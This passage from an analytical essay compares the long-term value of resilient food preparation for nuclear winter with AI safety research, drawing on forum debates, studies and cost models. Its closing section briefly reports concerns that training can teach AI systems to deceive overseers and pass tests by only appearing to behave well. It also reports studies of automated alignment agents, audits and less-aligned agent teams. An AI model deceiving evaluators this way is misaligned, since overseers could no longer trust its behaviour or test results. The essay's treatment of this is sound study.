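A commenter pointed out that a million years is how long mammal species last in general, not how long they last when they run out of food. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than a typical mammal, and that a severe food shortage would make them roughly as vulnerable as one. This makes the number coherent, but it still isn't evidence about famine. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the risk of human extinction from a winter with 150 Tg of soot would be between 1 in 100,000 and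 1 in 10,000. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, although for a harsher winter than Grilo had in mind.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could justify a probability of a few in a trillion for something as hard to model as nuclear war. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001% should put the overall risk at at least 0.0001%. When the modelled risk is this low, nearly all of the real risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The commenter's example was the models banks used for mortgage securities in 2007, which gave extremely low odds for defaults that then happened.

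Grilo answered that this argument is too general, since the human body is also complicated, yet nobody thinks a person might grow to ten metres. He had already allowed for unknown dangers, and his estimate would otherwise have been many orders of magnitude lower. If the superforecasters' estimate of 3.57 in a million per year were right, his model would be missing 99.9998% of the risk, which he found hard to believe. The commenter found it easy to believe, because a model that leaves out the main danger can miss almost all of the risk.

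The commenter has the stronger argument. Even a 1% credence that the risk is one in a million per year brings the estimate to one in 100 million, about 1,700 times what Grilo calculates. But *D* depends on the chance of extinction *given* a catastrophe, which is small on either view. Dividing the superforecasters' yearly figure, which Grilo considers far too high, by Grilo's 0.13% yearly chance of a large nuclear war makes *e* about 0.3%. Even that would put only a small fraction of future value at stake through extinction.

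Carl Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreed that a nuclear war with current weapons is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. Larger arsenals could change that. Countries had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, compared with about 14,000 when he wrote, and the world economy could now pay for far more than 70,000.

### Recovery

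Rodriguez's estimates do not cover the chance that humanity survives but stagnates, so they can't provide a value for *n*. Grilo thinks a worldwide collapse is very unlikely. He cites an estimate that a Russian first strike could destroy at most 65,300 square kilometres, about 3.4% of the world's urban area. But the burnt area is a poor guide to the risk of worldwide collapse, because a distant country can lose its industry without losing any buildings if fuel and spare parts stop arriving.

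Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to restart civilisation, says in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that if industry did collapse everywhere, a second industrial revolution would have to follow a different path from the first. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. But survivors would have advantages over people in 1750, including scrap metal, libraries and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible.

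Grilo argues that even extinction may not be final. He assumes that another species capable of building a civilisation would take 132 million years to evolve on average, which is double the time since the asteroid that killed most dinosaurs. He also assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, so the chance that no such species appears is e^(−1000/132), or 0.05%. But we know of only one case in which technological intelligence evolved, which is very little to base an average on.

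A rebuilt civilisation would also have to get through the invention of nuclear weapons and advanced AI again. If recovery were certain and its chances of getting through were as good as ours, the collapse would barely reduce the long-term future's value. If the new civilisation had fewer resources and its chances were a fifth lower, the collapse would destroy a fifth of that value. This loss is part of *v* in the formula.

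A collapse this deep would take a much worse war than the average large war in Grilo's analysis, in which famine kills about 4% of the world's population. After an average large war, most countries would still have factories and universities, and *n* would be close to zero, so most of *D* would have to come from changes in who builds AI and how.

### Which countries could still build AI

Shulman made this case in a comment on Grilo's post. Like Grilo, he thinks people who care about future generations should mostly work on AI, and he would judge efforts to protect neutral developing countries from nuclear winter mainly by the lives they save now. But he thinks Grilo greatly underestimates how much worse the future would be after a war that devastated NATO, its allies and Russia. He argues that such a war would disrupt international cooperation and might undo features of liberal democracy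 that exist partly by historical luck, and that governments might release secret stocks of biological weapons.

Shulman's main example is a war between NATO and Russia that largely destroys the NATO economies and their semiconductor supply chains. China would then dominate the world just as someone was about to build very powerful AI. He thinks this would greatly affect the chance of permanent totalitarianism, with one dictator's values overriding everyone else's. The argument doesn't require a severe nuclear winter, so someone who accepts Reisner's low soot estimates can still believe it.

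MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* describes how the first country with superintelligent AI might gradually turn into something like a world government if AI improves itself quickly. MacAskill therefore wants to prevent autocracies from becoming dominant. He doesn't consider a dominant democracy safe either, because it could turn autocratic once its rulers no longer need people to work or fight for them. He would rather see several countries share control.

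A war could also matter even if the surviving power's values were no worse than average, because that power would have less reason to compromise. Groups with different values can often give each other most of what they want while giving up little, particularly if AI makes everyone much richer. Forethought points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But a country usually compromises because others have something to offer or threaten, and rivals devastated by war have less of either.

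Grilo replied to Shulman that the United States might attack China too, to keep its lead, in which case the war would also damage China. He also thought there was little research on how much it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy builds powerful AI, or on how likely lock-in is. Shulman had co-written a paper on lock-in, but it mostly discussed whether lock-in is feasible, and Grilo wanted to know whether it is likely. He wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century were below one in 100 million.

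That number is hard to reconcile with his own estimates. Given his 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war before 2050, it would mean that fewer than one such war in three million leads to lock-in. That much confidence is unjustified if nobody has studied the question. Shulman replied briefly that he does not consider lock-in remote if the Chinese Communist Party leads AI development. He agreed that academics had published little on what happens if dictatorships develop AI.

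Grilo also suspects that debates about catastrophes follow a pattern in which researchers find the best-understood danger to be smaller than people feared, and the discussion then moves to dangers that are harder to study. This is a reason to be suspicious of large values of *v*, but not to set *v* near zero, because a danger that is hard to measure can still be large.

Grilo also argued that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism involves no major catastrophe. As evidence, he cited Metaculus users, who gave a 19% chance to an AI dystopia by 2050. If he is right, *D* is lower, because it counts only what a catastrophe adds. But a small absolute increase in the risk could still matter. If a dystopia is worth nothing and all other futures are equally good, a war that raised the chance of dystopia from 19% to 20% would destroy about 1.2% of future value, more than four times the loss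 through extinction based on the superforecasters' figure.

How much a war can destroy also depends on how good the future would have been without it. In another discussion, Shulman considers the view that a very good future is fragile because many separate things must all go right. On that view, most futures fall far short of the best one, so a catastrophe takes away little. But if people tend to correct their mistakes as they gain knowledge and wealth, an undamaged world has a good chance of turning out very well, and a permanent dictatorship would be an enormous loss. Shulman thinks we should give more weight in our decisions to the possibility that people do correct their mistakes, since that world holds far more value.

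Who leads afterwards depends heavily on the kind of war. A war between India and Pakistan could cut harvests in the United States and China, but neither country would be bombed, and both might keep their laboratories. A war between NATO and Russia could have the effect Shulman describes, and a war between the United States and China could badly damage both leading AI powers. What anyone could build would be limited by which chip factories survived. A volcanic eruption might hardly change the ranking of powerful countries.

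### Whether democracy would return

Two philosophers had already argued that catastrophes would be bad for democracy. Nick Beckstead warned in 2015 that a catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it struck the regions making most of that progress, and that authoritarian states could gain power relative to open societies. MacAskill argued in 2025 that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and that a society that started again would probably end up less democratic, because he thinks the world is more democratic now than it would be in most repeats of history.

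OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, argues that we can't be so confident. In the scenario, a country falling behind in AI starts a war out of fear, and a severe nuclear winter follows that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. China, Russia and much of Africa and the Middle East would suffer about as badly as the United States and Europe. Australia and New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa would fare best. They are far from the likely targets, the ocean keeps many of them warmer, and they produce a lot of food relative to their populations. Most of them are also democracies.

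OscarD partly relied on language models to identify these regions, but better evidence supports the choice of Australia. Xia and colleagues found that Australia's main crops and sea fish together would yield 24% *more* than usual in the second year after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. But Australians might still struggle to build advanced AI, because Australia and New Zealand have only about 30 million people between them and import most of their advanced equipment. After a less severe war, a damaged great power with hundreds of millions of people might recover faster and build AI first. So the argument is strongest for wars destructive enough to delay AI by decades, and weaker for the smaller wars that make up most of the risk.

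OscarD gives several reasons to expect democracy to return in the long run. Survivors would remember it, at least if they rebuilt industry within a few hundred years. Countries with inclusive political institutions also tend to grow richer, so the first communities to reindustrialise may well be democratic. And democracy seems to have arisen independently in about four of 74 civilisations: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois Confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico. The language model Claude compiled and scored the list, and OscarD checked the borderline cases. At that rate, about one in 18, thirty isolated states would have roughly an 80% chance of including at least one that invents democracy. But the calculation assumes that very different societies are comparable, and one democracy among thirty states would make little difference unless it also became powerful.

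The sixth century offers a rough test of whether societies with broad political participation cope better with a colder climate. Large volcanic eruptions in 536, 540 and 547 dimmed the sun and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by 1 to 2 °C for more than a decade. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine compared 20 societies that lived through this period. He scored each on how widely its leaders shared power, using historical and archaeological evidence such as whether monuments glorified its rulers. He also scored how much each society changed between the roughly 20 years before 536 and the 20 years after, on six measures including population, conflict, and famine and disease.

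Societies whose leaders kept power to themselves changed more, with a correlation of 0.465. Differences in political participation would account for about a fifth of the variation in how much societies changed. Peregrine also found that conflict increased less where participation was broad, but this link disappeared once he controlled for how many levels of government a society had. With only 20 cases and several outcomes, some results could be due to chance. The dating is also loose, since some evidence comes from up to a century before or after 536.

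Peregrine thinks the cooling was similar to what would follow a war with about 100 small nuclear weapons, so his results provide little evidence about much harsher winters. The societies he studied also didn't lose their trading partners to bombs. He measured stability, which is only part of what matters here, because a dictatorship can also be stable. The study provides some evidence that participatory societies remain stable through a cold decade, but almost none that they would come to dominate afterwards.

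Denkenberger replied to OscarD that it may not be enough for democracy and good values to recover eventually, because in the meantime the world might be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could become permanent. Even if bad values would normally fade after a generation, people who built powerful AI during that time might give it those values, and the AI could then keep them in place.

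His reply matters most when a war leaves at least one advanced AI project running. Suppose a war kills 5% of the world's people and the leading laboratory survives, three years away from transformative AI. The government in charge might be ruling by emergency decree, and neither its citizens nor its rivals would have had time to recover. If a collapse instead delayed AI by a century, the emergency would be long over, and the kind of society that had grown up since would matter. The number of deaths is a poor guide to *v* because a smaller war shortly before transformative AI could do more damage to the values that shape it than a larger war that delays it by generations.

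### Whether survivors would cooperate

MacAskill expects a culture that has lived through a global catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. OscarD expects values to end up about as good as they are now. Ruthless people might do better in the first months by looting, but over several years communities whose members help each other should survive better than others.

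We know more about this than about most of the questions that affect *D*, because researchers have studied how people behave after real wars. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combines the results of 16 papers on wars in places such as Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Israel. Some of the papers used surveys about voting, trust and membership of local groups. Others used games played for real money, in which people might, for instance, divide a sum between themselves and an anonymous stranger. People who had suffered more violence tended to be more cooperative. This held for men and women and for victims and perpetrators, and the effect did not fade with time.

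In the largest study from Sierra Leone, researchers surveyed more than 10,000 households three to five years after the civil war of 1991–2002. They asked whether the war had killed, injured or displaced anyone in the household, and 44% reported a death. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than people from other households, and 2.6 points more likely to vote. They were also more likely to help maintain local roads.

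These findings count against the idea that survivors turn on each other, but they don't show that a war makes a whole country more cooperative. The Sierra Leone survey compares people who suffered more in the war with people who suffered less. If the war made everyone less trusting of their government, for example, this comparison would miss it. The war was also far less extreme than a large nuclear war would be. It killed more than 50,000 civilians, a little over 1% of the population, and British and UN troops helped to end it, whereas after a large nuclear war there might be nobody able to send troops.

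Whom people cooperate with matters even more for AI. Bauer and colleagues found signs that violence mostly makes people more generous towards their own village or group. They call this speculative because few of the studies defined outsiders consistently. They warn that such loyalty could harden divisions and help to explain why many countries soon return to war. People who cooperate closely with their neighbours and distrust foreigners may rebuild a town quickly but find it very hard to agree with a former enemy on limits to AI. So OscarD could be right about life within communities while MacAskill is right about relations between states, which matter more for whether countries race to build AI.

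### Whether survivors would rush or restrain AI

Cotton-Barratt, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, expects the powers that survive a nuclear war to be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI. He expects them to put less effort into doing it carefully or considering a pause. A commenter suggested that people who had seen technology nearly destroy civilisation might instead fear dangerous inventions and try hard to avoid another catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt found this plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so after a nuclear war. He thought it somewhat more likely that survivors would create a genuine world government to stop history from repeating itself. MacAskill also hopes that a catastrophe would serve as a warning, but he expects the effect to be small and thinks it could go the other way if countries became more suspicious of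 each other.

Both reactions could happen at once. A population could be terrified of AI while its government believed that an enemy was about to build it. The government's response would then depend on how close the competition was. Shulman argues that a tighter race between countries leaves less time for making AI safe, because no country can slow down without falling behind. By the same reasoning, a war that left one country far ahead could give it time to be careful, but also the power to impose its values on everyone else. A war that left several damaged countries at about the same level could reduce the danger of a single ruler but make it more likely that someone builds an AI nobody can control.

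An agreement to go slowly would also be harder to reach. Forethought compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each country could gain by secretly racing ahead, but countries can learn to cooperate if they can see and respond to what the others do. Before a war, China and the United States could build trust by starting with small promises, such as limits on new power stations. After a war, they would start with less trust and perhaps have fewer satellites, inspectors and diplomats to check that the other side was keeping its word.

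The lesson people drew from a catastrophe would depend on its cause. If a false alarm started a war, many would blame the weapons and the machines that gave the warning, and might accept strict controls on AI. If a country attacked because it was losing the race to build AI, as in OscarD's scenario, its enemies could conclude that they should have moved faster. A volcanic winter would give people no reason to fear technology and no new enemy, so its effect on caution about AI would depend mostly on how governments treated each other during the famine.

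## What resilient food work could change

Food work enters the formula through *f*, the share of the lost future value that one unit of it averts. A food researcher can only affect that loss at several removes. She writes a plan or builds a pilot plant, and after a catastrophe farmers and factories produce more food sooner than they would have. Fewer people starve, governments have less reason to hoard food or fight over it, trade and cooperation hold up better, and whoever builds transformative AI does so under better institutions. Each step can fail. It helps to split *f* into two parts:

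***f* = *kh***

*k* is the average share of the famine that one unit of work prevents, and *h* is the share of *D* that would disappear if nobody starved. Researchers have published guesses for *k* since 2016. *h* is harder to estimate because a nuclear war would also do damage that food could not repair.

### From a plan to food that people can eat

On Xia and colleagues' assumptions, 1.2 billion people would go without food after Grilo's average large nuclear war. Feeding them would take about 210 million tonnes of dry sugar or starch a year, somewhat more than all the sugar the world makes now. A factory that opens in the third year would be too late for most of them, so preparation is most useful where it lets production start months sooner.

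Much of the basic technology exists. Farmers already grow seaweed and mushrooms for sale, and a few companies make protein from gas-fed bacteria, mostly as animal feed. But nobody has expanded any of these industries as fast as a famine would demand, and because nobody can test them in a real nuclear winter, researchers depend on models. *2023 ALLFED Marginal Funding Appeal* (JuanGarcia, 2023) describes modelling work on seaweed and on crop relocation, or planting hardier crops where the usual ones can no longer grow. It lists both among the most promising ways to produce food in a nuclear winter.

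The physical work ALLFED proposed was more modest. In the *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal*, it sought money for extruders, small-scale plants and rope twisters (seaweed farmers grow much of their crop on ropes, so a rope shortage could delay the rest of seaweed production). It also wanted to help governments in the United States, Australia, Argentina and elsewhere turn its research into national plans.

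Two years later, JuanGarcia (2025) wrote in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* that ALLFED had scoped out the technology to feed everyone even in some of the most extreme scenarios, but that the policy and economic pathways still needed work. Those gaps are large, because a paper mill's owner won't convert it to make sugar unless someone pays, and a government that has never heard of the idea won't offer to pay in the first chaotic weeks after a catastrophe.

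The field is also tiny. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of ALLFED's main funders, had granted it nearly $1.3 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked donors for $800,000 to avoid losing half of ALLFED's 2025 budget, which implies a full budget of about $1.6 million. He said funders were shifting towards AI safety.

### How much of the famine preparation could prevent

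The most useful figures for *k* come from Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally*. They guessed how likely resilient foods would be to feed everyone who would otherwise starve, given different amounts of preparation. Grilo calculated averages from their ranges and converted the costs to 2022 dollars. The last column shows the gain from each step divided by its cost.

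| Preparation | Chance of feeding everyone (95% range) | Average chance | Cost of the added step | Gain per million dollars, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was in 2016 | 0.1–1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| With a plan | 1–10% | 3.8% | $4.6 million | 0.74 |
| With a plan and research | 3–30% | 11% | $32 million | 0.23 |
| With a plan, research and development | 7–70% | 26% | $32 million | 0.46 |
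| With all of these and training | 9–90% | 50% | $32 billion | 0.0007 |

Training costs hundreds of times as much as everything before it, so the case for resilient foods depends on the first three steps. Together they cost about $69 million and raise the chance of feeding everyone to about 26%. That makes *k* about 0.38% per million dollars. *k* should be a little higher, because a plan that fed half of the hungry would count as a failure in the table.

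Denkenberger and Pearce concluded that saving a life through resilient food work would cost at most $400, and that each day of delay would lead to between 100 and 40,000 more deaths in expectation. They considered other causes besides nuclear winter, such as extreme weather in several farming regions at once, and in their abstract they put the yearly risk of a 10% fall in world food production from such causes at about 1%.

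Grilo combined their guesses about cost and effectiveness with his own estimate of famine deaths and got $29 per life saved, compared with about $5,000 for GiveWell's top charities. He thinks the work is probably about 100 times less effective than this, which would make *k* 0.0038% per million dollars and the cost per life about $2,900. He expects the lower figure because of the optimiser's curse: if you compare many causes using rough estimates, the top ones rank highly partly because the errors happened to favour them, so their estimates tend to fall when someone looks more closely.

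This is a good reason to expect a lower number, but we can't tell from it how much lower. Grilo doesn't say which of the guesses is wrong. Cutting the estimate by a factor of 100 would also put the effect of the full programme at about 0.26%, which is less than Denkenberger and Pearce expected with no further preparation. However, Denkenberger is hardly a neutral judge of this work, since he later founded a charity to do it. We could learn more from a timed trial in which a government and a company convert a factory than from more guesses.

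The next million dollars may also do less than the average million. At $1.6 million a year, ALLFED would need more than 40 years to spend $69 million, and even a good plan may achieve little without pilot plants. But a first plan is cheap and has the best return in the table, so a small organisation could reasonably start with one.

Denkenberger and Pearce guessed that a plan would stay useful for 3 to 30 years and research for 6 to 60. Grilo's $29 figure is based on more than 22 years of protection. If transformative AI is six years away, only the protection in those six years can affect how AI turns out, and a programme that takes three years to finish will miss half of it. So shorter timelines make food work less valuable for how AI turns out, both by reducing *p* and by leaving more of the remaining risk in the years before the work is ready.

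Denkenberger and colleagues, whose models favour food over AI safety, estimated *f* for a full programme directly. In their survey of eight people, the average estimate was that the programme would prevent 28% of the long-term damage from a full-scale nuclear war, with a 5th percentile of 3% and a 95th percentile of 90%. A separate model by co-author Anders Sandberg gave 25%. Both figures are close to the 26% chance of feeding everyone. If *k* is about 26% for the full programme, *h* must be close to 1, which means that preventing the famine would prevent almost all of the long-term damage.

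That is hard to accept for a war between NATO and Russia. Much of the loss Shulman worries about would come from destroyed democracies and chip factories, and that loss would remain even if nobody went hungry. *h* could be much closer to 1 after a volcanic eruption, because famine would be most of the catastrophe.

### Whether countries that can feed everyone would cooperate

MacAskill wanted a fuller argument for resilience. Denkenberger answered that countries in a nuclear winter would by default ban food exports and fight over the remaining food. He thinks more countries would cooperate if they realised that doing so could feed everyone, and that the world would have better values afterwards. He expects the same from preparing for the loss of industry, for instance by planning to generate electricity with vehicles that run on gas from wood. Fewer people would kill each other over scarce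 goods, which he thinks would make a global dictatorship and AI with bad values less likely.

Even if every country would rather keep trading, each may ban exports to protect itself if it expects the others to stop, leaving them all worse off. A credible plan for resilient food could prevent this before any extra food was produced, because it would give governments a reason to expect enough later. This matters because governments can ban exports within days, while new foods would take much longer to arrive. But a plan would do little to persuade a government that wanted to use food as a weapon, or one that couldn't survive a rise in bread prices.

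Grilo's estimate of deaths from a large war assumes that countries continue trading food. In the comments, he calculated that if the cooling ended that trade completely, deaths would rise from 4.4% to 9.4% of the world's population, or by about 440 million people. If people also kept feeding grain to livestock and wasting food as they do now, about 25% would die.

Denkenberger thinks 25% could be the right expectation without serious preparation. Farmers might lose their supplies of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and law and order could break down in some countries. Grilo pointed out that if nobody adapts to the famine at all, nobody uses the plans either, so food work is worth nothing in that scenario. Denkenberger replied that planning and pilot projects make such a disastrous response less likely. This is reasonable, but it depends on people reading and trusting the plans, a step that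 ALLFED itself describes as unfinished.

Grilo puts more weight on who gets the food than on how much there is. Famines have historically struck only low-income countries, and he expects rich countries that escape heavy bombing to respond well. One of his examples suggests how far rationing might stretch a limited food supply. People in the Central African Republic averaged 1,729 kilocalories a day in 2015, less than the 1,911 that Xia and colleagues treat as the minimum, and nutritional deficiencies killed an estimated 0.06% of the population that year. At that lower ration, the same food would feed about 10% more people, which in theory is more than enough to cover the 4.4% who starve in Grilo's average large war.

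Real rationing would be less even, with some people getting much less than the average, and Grilo suspects that the official figures for deaths from undernutrition are about ten times too low. Still, the calculation supports his main point that sharing would matter more than new food in the wars that make up most of the risk.

He expects most of the deaths to be in sub-Saharan Africa. People there have as much claim to food as anyone, but their governments are unlikely to decide how transformative AI turns out, so saving lives there might hardly change *D*.

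Counting deaths probably understates how much resilient food work could affect the countries that build AI. A rich country could lose few people to hunger and still spend years with empty shops, rationing and a government that rules by decree. If food plans spared China or the United States that kind of emergency, they could affect how AI turns out even if they saved few lives there.

A longtermist might then choose different countries from someone who wants to save as many lives as possible. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) puts the upper bound on the cost of saving a life there at $20,000, 50 times the bound for the whole world. Denkenberger and Pearce still considered that cost a bargain compared with the millions of dollars that Americans usually pay to save a life.

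### Grilo's country model

Grilo also tried to calculate the benefit for the long-term future, in a separate model covering 145 countries. It goes through five steps:

1. He takes Xia and colleagues' estimate of how much food each country would produce without adapting, and softens the fall with a guess about adaptation. On his central guess, a country whose harvest dropped to a quarter of normal would end up with half its normal food production.
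2. He turns the change in calories into a change in income per person, using the way the two moved together in that country between 1960 and 2021. He assumes the population falls by the same share. If income per person drops by 20%, the whole economy shrinks by 36%.
3. He uses each country's past incomes and democracy scores to predict how democratic it would be at the lower income. From this he predicts a wider index, an average of 14 measures that cover democracy, peace, happiness, charitable giving and more. He chose six of the measures, and ChatGPT suggested the other eight.
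4. He averages the index across countries, giving each one a weight in proportion to its economy, as a stand-in for its influence on the future.
5. He guesses how much of the change in this global average would carry over into the value of the long-term future.

In the last step, he uses the formula

**future value after ÷ before = (global index after ÷ before)^(1 − *r*)**

where *r* is a "recovery factor". If *r* is 0, future value falls by the same share as the index. If *r* is 1, the world recovers fully. Above 1, a fall in the index makes the future *better*. Grilo draws *r* from a bell curve with a 25% chance of being below 0 and a 25% chance of being above 1. The table shows how much future value he thinks the world would gain if it completely prevented the food shock in every country.

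| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | Average gain in future value | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance that the effect is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | −2.4% to 3.0% | 41% |
| 27 | 1.7% | −3.8% to 9.5% | 32% |
| 150 | 5.5% | −9.7% to 22.7% | 26% |

Most of the one-in-three chance of harm comes from the guess about *r*, not from a finding about famine. Even if the global index were certain to fall, *r* would have a 25% chance of being above 1, and preventing the famine would then count as harmful in the model. The rest comes from runs in which the index rises during the famine, usually because less democratic countries lose more of their economic weight.

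The weights also explain the odd results for single countries. For 59 of the 145 countries, preventing the food shock in that country alone is harmful on average. With 27 Tg of soot, the future gains 2.1% if only the United States avoids its food shock, and loses 2.1% if only China does. Taken literally, these results imply that helping the United States alone would do more good than helping everyone.

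Grilo finds this troubling too. He notes that in his model the future would improve if the economies of China, Egypt, India, Iran and Russia shrank to nothing, provided the democracies were unaffected. He says this confuses him, because he also believes that worse values make a great-power war or a global dictatorship more likely. The model leaves out how countries react to each other, such as a starving nuclear power attacking its neighbours or an exporter closing its ports for fear that others will. Denkenberger's argument is about these reactions, so the model isn't evidence for or against it.

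He calls the assumptions quite speculative for several other reasons. He leaves out bombed infrastructure, civil war and the collapse of governments. His links between food, income and democracy are correlations from ordinary decades and may not be causal. The largest one-year fall in world cereal production between 1990 and 2020 was 2.8%, so the data include nothing like a nuclear winter. The link between income and democracy can also be loose. In Britain, income per person fell by 7% from 1918 to 1919, while the country's democracy score rose by half.

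Some of the model's results are hard to believe, even given its own assumptions. Grilo reports that 5 Tg of soot would cut the average country's calorie supply per person by 82%, although its food production would fall by less than 2% before any adaptation. The 82% figure, at least, must be a mistake. In the model, the world's population also shrinks by 908 million after 5 Tg, more than three times the number of people Xia and colleagues found would go without food.

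The results for single countries also don't fit research well. If an ALLFED engineer finds a faster way to make sugar from wood, anyone can use it, and Grilo acknowledges that other countries could build on one country's work. The results fit a national plan or food reserve better, though these can also reduce panic abroad.

For anyone who accepts the model anyway, it supplies the missing number. At the 22 Tg of Grilo's average large war, preventing the whole food shock would add about 1.5% to future value. This corresponds to *hD* in the formula. Multiplying it by *k* gives *Df* for a million dollars of food work:

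- With Denkenberger and Pearce's guesses, it is about 55 millionths of future value.
- With Grilo's hundredfold reduction, it is about 0.55 millionths.

Both apply only if the catastrophe happens, and both leave out whatever food plans would do for trade and peace between countries.

### Whether preparation makes war more likely

If leaders think their people could survive a nuclear winter, they may fear nuclear war a little less. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. In the discussion of *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods*, a defender of alternate foods argued that food plans would not undermine deterrence. A country that can kill half of its enemy's population can deter an attack, and even 100 weapons would probably be enough. A missile shield is more dangerous, because it could remove the threat of retaliation and make a first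 strike attractive.

Published guesses of how much moral hazard would reduce the long-term cost-effectiveness of food work are small. In the work of Denkenberger and colleagues, survey respondents guessed 4% for a full-scale nuclear war, and Sandberg guessed 0.4%. For a 10% food shortfall, their guesses were 2% and 0.04%, respectively. Grilo also expects the effect to be minor, but nobody has measured it.

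A programme that averts a share *f* of the damage does harm overall only if moral hazard multiplies the chance of war by more than 1/(1 − *f*). A programme that averted 26% of the damage would have to make war about 35% more likely, which is hard to imagine. But if Grilo's hundredfold reduction is right and the programme averts only 0.26%, a 0.26% increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. So moral hazard is a more serious objection for people who doubt that food work is effective, at least if leaders overestimate how well the plans would work.

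For now, few leaders know about resilient foods. By one early estimate, only about 700,000 people worldwide had heard of the idea. That limits the moral hazard, but also the benefit Denkenberger hopes for, because plans can't reassure governments that don't know about them.

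## AI safety technical research before and after a catastrophe

The value of technical safety research depends on its gain in an undamaged world (*a*) and the share of that gain that would survive a catastrophe (*s*). We can work out *a* from several published guesses, but nobody seems to have published one for *s*.

### How technical research could make AI safer

Companies train AI systems largely by trial and error, rewarding outputs that people approve of so that the system becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky worries that people who are mistaken will reward wrong answers and so unintentionally teach a system to deceive them. Tests may miss the problem, because a system that is good at appearing to behave well can look the same as one that does behave well.

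Karnofsky thinks researchers only need methods that work until early safe AI can do large amounts of further safety research. So it matters a lot whether AI can do this research, and by 2026 there was some evidence that it can do part of it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to improve models' behaviour. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the model's scores on three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model, and they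 rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Other researchers try to read what happens inside a model. Its internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. In activation steering, someone finds a direction in which those numbers shift when the model behaves a certain way, then pushes them in that direction. The agents steered the small model into giving less sycophantic answers, then trained it on those answers. The gains were modest. The agents closed 23% and 29% of the sycophancy gap in the two full runs that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline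 for later comparisons. Steering can also change a model's behavior without revealing its aims. Karnofsky hopes that "digital neuroscience" will one day let people read a system's aims directly, which would be a much bigger achievement.

Researchers also build tests for dangerous behaviour, such as Petri, an open-source tool that tries to provoke such behaviour from a model in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues ran Petri for one, three and five turns, and the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every case. But a test covers only what its designers thought of. When the agents practised on a single public test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Testing one model at a time can also miss problems that appear in groups. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, researchers at Anthropic found that teams of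 AI agents produced solutions that were more effective than those of single agents, but less aligned with people's intentions and values.

Most of these results come from small models. In an early attempt with a model closer to a real product, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released one. The scores are close, but Sonnet 5 had practised on the same kind of audit, and the unfinished model had already received some safety training.

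### What a million dollars or a career achieves

Every published estimate of safety research's effect on AI risk depends on a guess. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) guesses that the AI safety community as a whole has lowered existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. He calculates the community's cost by assuming 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 each per year for three to seven years. He then divides that cost by the reduction in risk to get $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points).

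The guess about the field's total effect matters most, because it alone spans a factor of 200. NunoSempere justifies it only by saying the effect isn't completely insignificant and is definitely below 5%. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspects the effect is larger and the community smaller than he assumes, but also that researchers cost more.

If an existential catastrophe would destroy all future value, averting one basis point of risk adds about 0.01% to future value. His median estimate is then 3.7 millionths of future value per million dollars, and his mean is 14 millionths. The mean is the right figure for comparing expected values, but it depends heavily on the most optimistic guesses. Both figures describe the average dollar spent so far. The next dollar probably does less if people tackled the most promising projects first. However, NunoSempere thinks that a selective training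 programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, does at least as well as the average.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, builds in diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%. If the current risk is *R* and people have put in *N* researcher-years, one more year lowers the risk by about

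**0.074 × *R* ÷ *N***

where 0.074 is the number of halvings in a 5% cut. Hazem, a first-year university student, used 0.75% for *R* and credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that their estimate was 25%. Hazem had relied on Claude to find sources, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

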